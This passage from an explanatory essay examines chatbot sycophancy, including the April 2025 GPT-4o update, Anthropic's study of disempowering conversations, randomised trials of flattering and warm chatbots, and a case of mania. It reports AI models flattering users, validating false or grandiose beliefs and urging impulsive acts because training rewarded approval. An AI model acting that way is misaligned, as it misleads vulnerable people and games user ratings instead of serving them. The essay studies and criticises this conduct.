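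Feedback between a user and a chatbot can strengthen beliefs in a similar way. In a simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini played both a paranoid user and a chatbot in 300 ten-turn conversations, and each side's paranoia increased the other's. In a mathematical model by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, 2026), a sycophantic chatbot could make even a perfectly rational user dangerously confident in a false belief. This could happen even when the chatbot made no false claims or the user knew that it might be sycophantic. Neither model includes elevated mood, which might worsen these effects by weakening the user's judgement. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that people normally test their emotions against someone else's view, but a chatbot that always validates those emotions amplifies them.

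A developer who wanted to break the loop would have to decide which of a person's states to judge the assistant by. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this and find problems with all of them. If the developer judges each reply by the user's state at the time, the system gains by making the user easier to please. Judging the whole conversation by the user's final state makes this worse, because the system can ignore any earlier objections.

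Judging by the user's initial state is like relying on the advance statements that some psychiatric patients make while they are well. It would help the man with the physics theory if the developer had recorded his preferences a month earlier, but a record that began at four in the morning would lock in his elated judgement. Planning further ahead doesn't reliably help either. It can reveal long-term harms, such as the trust that a website loses through clickbait, but it also gives the system more time to benefit from changing the user.

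The most cautious of the eight options allows the assistant to influence someone only if that person would rate the result at least as highly as no assistance, whatever state they were in. The man might accept a question about his sleep in any mood. But if he would object to every sober reply when elated and to every elating reply when calm, the only acceptable policy might be to do nothing.

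## Which replies real users rate highly

Experiments with simulated users can show that a model is able to learn to flatter, but not how real people rate flattery. OpenAI and Anthropic have published evidence on that. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it was too sycophantic, although users had liked it in tests. Anthropic analysed more than half a million conversations that users of its assistant, Claude, had rated.

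### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI switched ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Being urged to act on impulse might have been the most dangerous of these for the man with the physics theory, who was already planning to leave his job.

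OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. This time it wanted to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of the user and more recent data. One of the changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had good reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

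An added reward can have this effect even if the primary one stays the same, because the model is trained on the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 0.2 points lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.5 points higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the frank reply scores 0.06 points higher overall. At 30%, the flattering reply scores 0.01 points higher, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI's account doesn't include the actual weights.

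Several things changed at once, so the episode doesn't show what the thumbs reward did by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence about cause because it varied only the weight on hearts.

### Thumbs as a reward and as a reason to launch

The update also got through OpenAI's checks before release. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

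OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. The testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it launched the update.

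Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore changed how the updated model replied, because they were a reward in training, and also helped OpenAI decide whether to release it. If OpenAI stopped training on these ratings but still used them to choose what to release, it would probably select for flattery less strongly, because it would be choosing among a few finished models instead of repeatedly adjusting one.

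If developers use thumbs-up ratings for both training and A/B testing, a model that has learned to earn them through flattery will probably earn them in the test too, so the flattery is likely to look like an improvement. The expert testers' opinions were more useful here because they didn't depend on users' ratings.

### How OpenAI chose between versions

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail about the decision. Engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, which employees called HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return visits, a measure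 of engagement, counted in its favour along with users' opinions of the replies.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. This suggests a more specific warning than the one in OpenAI's own account, which describes testers who felt that something was slightly off.

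ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as the update launched. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

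The previous version, GG, dated from late March and also had problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. In March, he had also received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Since OpenAI says it introduced the thumbs reward in the April update, that reward can't explain all of ChatGPT's flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This diagnosis is simpler than the one OpenAI published, but the two are compatible if the April changes made an existing problem worse.

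Users liked HH in the A/B tests and hated it in public, possibly because such tests report averages. If a flattering version raised approval by five percentage points among 80% of users and lowered it by ten among the rest, overall approval would rise by two points, and the unhappy fifth could still post many complaints on social media. Praise may also become more annoying after a few days. OpenAI's explanation is that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

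### What OpenAI says it optimises for

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider letting volunteers try some models early. It said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for their behaviour.

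The company still had commercial reasons to care about engagement. It told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that its aim was "healthy engagement", and that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target could easily affect which version a company chooses to release, even though it isn't a training reward.

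In *Our Approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue. A later edition of the Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Under that passage, the model should consider how the user might respond to consequences they had overlooked or to a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, for instance, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about their later opinion as a decision they have already made.

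An assistant that followed this rule could ask the man with the physics theory how he would pay his rent after resigning, and leave the decision to him. But the passage describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and doesn't specify how much weight users' ratings should have in training. Anyone who wants to optimise "user benefit" also has to measure it first, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are one of the easiest measurements to get.

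### Half a million rated conversations

The April update reveals little about which replies users liked. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, examined this by looking for conversations that could "disempower" a user. In the paper's sense, a person is disempowered when they come to believe something false, make a value judgement that doesn't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

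A transcript seldom shows whether any of this happened, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for coding help. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale but good enough to pick out broad patterns.

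They first applied this method to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to give the user false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). False beliefs most often came from Claude validating what the user already thought rather than inventing something. Typically, the user asked for validation, got it, built on it and asked for more.

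A later Anthropic analysis of people seeking personal guidance, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, found a similar concentration. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Flattery can therefore be frequent on subjects where answers are hard to check, even when the overall rate is low.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Clicking either thumb sends Anthropic the conversation up to that point. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up, which is the baseline in the table.

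| Type of conversation | What it might look like | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for false beliefs | Claude confirms that the user is a prophet | Above baseline |
| Moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements | Claude declares the user's partner "toxic" | Above baseline |
| Moderate or severe potential for distorted actions | Claude writes a break-up message for the user to send | Above baseline |
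| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | "You've opened my eyes" | Above baseline |
| Signs that the user made a value judgement that wasn't their own | The user regrets having adopted Claude's verdict | Well below baseline |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | "I should have listened to my own intuition" | Well below baseline |

The first three rows are the main result. If users had noticed the potential for harm and disliked it, they should have rated these conversations lower than average. Since the baseline is already about 80%, these conversations' advantage over it can't be more than about 20 percentage points.

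Timing may explain part of that advantage. The share of thumbs-up rose from 73–76% in late 2024 to about 84% in late 2025. Conversations with disempowering potential also became more common over that period, particularly after May 2025, so more of them come from months when users rated everything more favourably. If such conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would put their share of thumbs-up about 0.9 points above the baseline. Comparing conversations only with others from the same month would remove this effect. The pattern did hold within every subject area, so it isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

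The data have other limits, most of which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge:

- **Whole conversations.** The researchers classified everything up to the rated message, so a user may have clicked because of a useful recipe at the end of a conversation that had earlier gone wrong.
- **No alternative replies.** Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who seek validation may be generous raters whatever they get, as some elated users may be.
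- **Self-selection.** Only some users click, and they probably do so more often when a conversation is unusually good or bad.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a subject became more popular in months when its disempowering potential was higher. The correlation was .92 for mental health and psychology and −.92 for software development. These correlations are weaker evidence than the ratings, because any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. The researchers also point out that the same pattern could arise if users disliked disempowering replies in every subject but disliked them less in some.

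### Mistakes that users don't notice

The last three rows of the table show what happened after some users went along with Claude. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say it didn't sound like them or that they had regretted it instantly. Their conversations had low ratings. Others had come to believe in conspiracies or police surveillance, and had ended relationships, lost money or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief, and conversations of this kind had high ratings.

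The researchers' method of identifying these cases exaggerates the contrast. The classifier counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret and linked it to Claude, and someone who has just done so is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The signs of an adopted false belief include grateful remarks, which probably go with good ratings. The comparison still shows that a thumbs-down depends on the user recognising the mistake, and that someone can be badly misled and still approve, but it can't show that false beliefs please people more than bad scripts do.

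Users may also adopt false beliefs more often than they take actions they regret. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, compared with 0.018% for regretted actions. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret something later may never return to the conversation to mention it.

Ratings also depend on how soon a mistake becomes obvious. A badly judged text message can bring an angry reply within minutes, while the user still has the conversation open. The man with the physics theory may not find out for months that resigning was a mistake. If he is manic, he may be unable to see that anything is wrong until the episode fades. By then his thumbs-up may already have helped train a newer model.

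Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because users often hand over their judgement willingly and Claude goes along with it. The company says its safeguards mostly check individual exchanges and may miss a problem that develops over many of them.

### Does a reward model correct for this?

Companies don't have to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic trains reward models, which it calls preference models, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. Such a model might give disempowering replies low scores even though users like them, so Sharma and colleagues tested one.

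To find conversations likely to draw disempowering replies from Claude, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 that ended with a user asking the assistant to confirm a claim, give a moral verdict or make a decision. They had another model answer each one ten times, with instructions to be as validating and directive as possible, and kept the 360 conversations that most reliably drew disempowering replies. They then collected 32 replies to each of these from Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, and had Opus judge which replies were disempowering.

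To test which replies the preference model scored highly, the researchers kept the highest-scoring of N replies, much as Chai's app did. A larger N selects more strongly for high-scoring replies. As N rose to 32, disempowering replies became neither much rarer, as they should have if the model penalised them, nor much more common, as they should have if it shared the tendency in users' ratings.

The preference model did not strongly favor disempowering replies, which is mildly reassuring compared with the thumbs data. But it also didn't reliably rank better replies above them when better ones were available. Training an assistant to score well on this model would leave the problem roughly unchanged.

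One example shows why the result is hard to interpret. A tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks Claude to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat, take a break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice, but says that the user knows their situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that people would prefer the first reply about 73% of the time.

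Many people would agree with that choice, and it is hard to see how being told to eat lunch harms anyone. Opus still classed the first reply as disempowering. The researchers also found that Opus sometimes gave different verdicts on replies that seemed no different. Some test conversations involved grandiose beliefs, where validation could be much more harmful, but the overall result combines these with requests for help with chores and toddlers. A preference model could handle one kind of conversation well and the other badly without changing the total much.

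### Users who dislike flattery

Many people notice flattery and object to it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 keywords related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that 54,014 people wrote in the second half of 2025.

An estimated 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy, and about 10% expressed positive ones. Another 8% concerned custom instructions for reducing it. These estimates come from counting words on lists, a method that can't reliably distinguish praise for flattery from praise for a way to stop it. They still suggest that neither view is rare among people who discuss the subject.

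Many of the complaints were practical. Users had to read past a compliment to reach the answer, or felt that praise meant nothing because every idea received it. One user tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad start-up ideas, and it endorsed them all. Others checked whether the answer changed when they put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or repeated it in a different tone. One person who had been sure that a project would succeed lost all motivation after learning that the model generally encouraged users, so an assistant's praise can leave someone worse off even after they stop believing it.

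Other users valued the validation, especially people who were isolated, had low self-esteem or were recovering from trauma. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. Noshin and colleagues conclude that companies should adapt an assistant's agreeableness to the situation instead of trying to remove it completely. These accounts are a good reason not to treat all warmth as a fault, but we can't tell from them whether the users would have done as well with a kind assistant that also disagreed with them. Controlled trials are a better way to find out.

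How users cope with flattery can also distort the ratings companies collect. Some told ChatGPT to challenge them, some learned to skip the compliments, and others moved to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Approval of the default replies could then rise even if the model didn't change, because fewer of the people who dislike those replies would still be rating them.

TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* covers users who still complained in 2026 that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. Such disagreements are hard to settle from complaints alone, because people have to notice flattery before they can object to it. In the Reddit study, only about 0.26% of users worried about inflated self-importance, and one of them wrote that GPT-4o had deluded other people into thinking they were geniuses. Someone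 who believes the praise is more likely to post about their supposed discovery than to complain about being flattered.

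## Do satisfied users end up better off? Evidence from trials

Randomised trials can test whether the version of an assistant that people like more also leaves them better off. Researchers assign people by chance to different versions, so the groups start out alike on average, and any later difference too large to be due to chance comes from the assistant. The researchers need to record both how much people like their version and how they do afterwards. Ratings from real conversations aren't enough, because they don't show how the same person would have fared with a different reply.

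In most of the trials so far, people preferred the warmer or more flattering version, but it did them no measurable good. Some trials found small harms. An app built specifically to improve wellbeing did better.

### One flattering conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint of the same name, the researchers told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

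Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the quality of its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum and read either a sycophantic or a critical reply. Forum users had judged the original poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. The effects were larger here. The sycophantic reply raised people's sense of being right by 43–62% and lowered their willingness to make amends by 21–28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault,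 compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Higher approval went with worse outcomes in all three experiments, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone because the alternative was an assistant that condemned the user. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people contrite. In the live chats, the critical version blamed everyone, presumably including a few people who had done nothing wrong.

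*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found less of an effect when 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic assistant didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two results can both be right, because blame and willingness to apologise are different things.

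Inflated self-regard is closer to the problem of the man with the physics theory. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested for it in three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, mostly about politics. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, challenged them or had no special instructions, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments added political issues such as abortion and immigration, and the models GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

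After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Their political views also became 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and their certainty in those views rose by 4.04 points (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). A chatbot that challenged users made their views 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts are small, but they followed one brief chat. GPT-4o without special instructions didn't significantly increase extremity, so the effect of a chatbot told to flatter may not extend to the ordinary product.

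People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots. They also saw them as unbiased, and saw the challenging ones as highly biased.

The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts and validation. The one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. A developer who removed the validation might therefore lose users' approval and still leave the one-sided facts in place. More hopefully, removing the one-sided facts might reduce approval only slightly.

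Flattering language doesn't always distort decisions. In an experiment whose abstract is quoted on the website Human Progress, 1,500 people made choices in 30 situations from economics and the social sciences, with advice from an AI model. The model used flattering language and gave more reasons for the choice each person already leaned towards, but on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts surveyed had not predicted this. Perhaps even lopsided advice contains points that people hadn't thought of, though an elated user who asks only for confirmation may get fewer of them.

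### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these tests of sycophancy. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations with one of three versions of GPT-4o or, in a control group, used no assistant for the study. One version affirmed what people thought, another challenged them, and the third stayed neutral, with a second pass of the model deleting any validating language from its replies. The researchers chose topics on which easy agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

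People liked the sycophantic version throughout. Compared with the neutral group, they felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. A company relying on thumbs-up ratings would probably have chosen this version.

The table compares the sycophantic and neutral groups on other outcomes. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically vary. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

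| Outcome | Sycophantic minus neutral | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | Borderline |
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
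| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |

The lack of an effect on self-regard is good news, but it conflicts with what Rathje and colleagues found. Differences between the trials could explain the conflict. Rathje and colleagues measured self-regard around a single political chat, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured it before and after three weeks of talk about personal problems. A boost from one conversation may wear off. People may also find it easier to feel superior after winning a political argument than after discussing their bad habits.

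The drop in social satisfaction is small, from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale, and the researchers had preregistered the measure only as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. They suggest that the people in participants' lives seemed worse compared with the sycophantic AI. Participants felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The three versions of the AI didn't differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing.

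In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick an assistant's personality would therefore not remove the problem.

### Advice that people follow

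In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people act on an assistant's advice and whether doing so helps them. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model's instructions differed slightly between these groups. A ninth group chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

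By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions from the chatbot. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. People whose chatbot flattered them more were also more likely to follow its advice, although this came from an exploratory analysis and the researchers hadn't varied the flattery. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

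Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, sleep, physical symptoms and social life into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had chatted about hobbies. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so neither group had a clear lasting advantage.

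Talking about their problems left people in a worse mood than talking about hobbies, but no worse off weeks later. Their mood after the conversation made it seem more harmful than it was, whereas flattery can make people feel good while harming them. A system trained to leave people in a good mood would have learned to avoid their problems and talk about hobbies.

The researchers also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. People who had followed it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their wellbeing had improved more. But the same was true in the hobby group. Following advice may be good for people whatever it concerns, or people who are ready to change may both follow advice and feel better. We can't tell which explanation is right from people's belief that the advice had helped.

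When the model had personal details about the user, people followed its advice slightly more often (77.7%, compared with 73.6%) and had slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up, but they did no better than people who had talked about hobbies. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it's possible that both kinds of conversation helped a little.

Averages can hide harm to individuals, so the researchers also counted people whose answers had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or had clearly worsened. Around 6–8% had, with similar proportions in each group. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but a filter replaced any reply it flagged as harmful before the participant could see it, a protection ordinary users may not have.

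### Liking fades but the wish to continue persists

The institute's other trial lasted four weeks and tracked liking day by day. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and adjusted how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user.

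The researchers varied the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Adding the pattern while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. At a setting of +1, the chatbot was warm, joked and claimed experiences of its own, while at −1 it was cold and formal. The topic also varied, with participants discussing either personal matters or British politics.

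On average, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable out of 100 than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, as people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. A company that compared the two in a single session would have overestimated the lasting advantage nearly threefold.

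Even at the start, more warmth increased appeal only up to a setting of about +0.5, and appeal was lower at +1. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 stood at +0.28, so developers who followed users' preferences would still have made their models warmer.

Participants stayed attached even as their enjoyment faded. Those with relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened slightly over the month. At the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish "liking" an experience from "wanting" more of it, and wanting can persist as liking fades, most severely in addiction. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this. Part of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly be ordinary regret.

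The researchers also sorted people by how their own liking and wanting changed:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting didn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

In the largest group, liking and wanting grew together, so a user who keeps coming back may well be enjoying the chatbot. But nearly a quarter of people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, and both groups could look the same in a company's retention figures. Relationship-seeking versions led to about one extra case of this second pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. These patterns are based on ratings and are not diagnoses of dependence.

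The warmth did not improve people's emotional or social health over the month. Emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a range of −0.05 to 0.05, narrow enough to exclude all but a very small average benefit or harm. Social health, meaning loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04, which could easily be chance. People did feel better immediately after talking to the warm versions, by 2.5 points more than with the cool ones, but this boost also shrank over time.

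The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had used the chatbot only once. Relative to these people, the politics group had improved and the personal group hadn't changed, so the researchers suggest that the personal group missed a benefit rather than being harmed. This comparison is weaker because they hadn't randomly assigned people to the one-session study.

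*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known four-week trial, examined engagement more than liking. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. In a week-by-week analysis, neither voice differed clearly from text in its effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use, and the assigned topics made no clear difference either.

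People who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after adjustment for their starting scores. The differences were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 points on the questionnaires for each standard deviation of extra use. Fang and colleagues didn't assign people to longer use, so loneliness may have led to the extra use rather than the reverse. Either way, a company that counted the extra minutes as a sign of benefit would have been wrong on average.

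### An app that did help

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, had a better result. It tested Flourish, an AI app designed to support wellbeing, against a control group. The two groups began with similar levels of positive affect, but the app group was ahead by 0.23 standard deviations at week four and 0.33 at week six, with about 350 people in each comparison. Belonging and closeness to the university also improved in the app group and stayed roughly flat in the control group.

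The study required participants to use the app only two days a week, but they averaged about 3.5, with wide variation. Willing use therefore accompanied good outcomes in this trial. The gain also grew between weeks four and six, whereas the boost from Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots faded.

The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even people who hardly used it, so the result doesn't come from selecting keen users. But positive affect would also rise in hypomania, so the improvement in belonging is better evidence that people's lives were going well. Six weeks is also too short to show whether the benefit lasts. The results may differ from those of the other trials because the developers built the app for a different purpose. Luettgau and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues tested general-purpose models, and both teams note that their results may not apply to systems designed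 for mental health.

### Elated users and longer periods

These trials provide very little evidence about people with mania. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users are in an elevated or psychotic state. At that rate, Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial would have included one or two such people. Even if a warm chatbot had lowered their emotional health by a full standard deviation, the trial's average would have fallen by less than 0.001 standard deviations, far too little to detect.

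Recruiting more such people would be hard to justify because a trial would assign some of them to an assistant that might make them worse. Luettgau and colleagues chose a general sample and a single structured conversation partly for ethical reasons, and they warn against applying their findings to vulnerable people who use chatbots for long periods. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery had no stronger effects on people with weaker social ties or more agreeable personalities, but we can't infer from this how it affects people in an episode.

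The questionnaires in both UK trials would probably have missed a manic episode. Both trials screened for depression and anxiety, but neither used a mania scale. Both also included the WHO-5, on which elation can count as wellbeing.

The trials also lasted only a few minutes to six weeks, which is shorter than many manic episodes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period, but without random assignment. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. The study adjusted for the many users who dropped out, but people whose friendships were already failing may have been more likely to keep talking to their chatbots.

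## Mania and grandiosity in conversations with chatbots

The trials were too small and too short to follow people into a manic episode. Most of the evidence on chatbots and mania comes from psychiatrists, journalists and a support group, who collected cases after things had gone wrong. A case can show exactly what a chatbot wrote to someone who was manic, but is much weaker evidence of how often this happens or what caused the episode.

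### A first episode over eight weeks

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who started using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. His conversations with it gradually moved on to self-development and then to deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, with delusions of grandeur and of reference (the belief that unrelated events have a special meaning for oneself).

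The man's delusions concerned the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to protect Europe by predicting the stock market. According to the two psychiatrists, ChatGPT consistently strengthened these beliefs. He contacted several politicians about his ideas.

As his behaviour became more erratic, he admitted himself to a psychiatric ward, but staff later gave him sedatives (benzodiazepines) against his will. The mania and delusions faded gradually after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full time.

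This is the strongest published case for the idea that a chatbot can start an episode. The man had no personal or family history of mental illness, had never used drugs as far as his history showed, and a physical examination found nothing wrong. Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood without an earlier diagnosis, so he might have become ill anyway. Over the eight weeks, rising energy could also have led him to chat more, and the chatting could have added to his excitement.

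### Mania after heavy drug use

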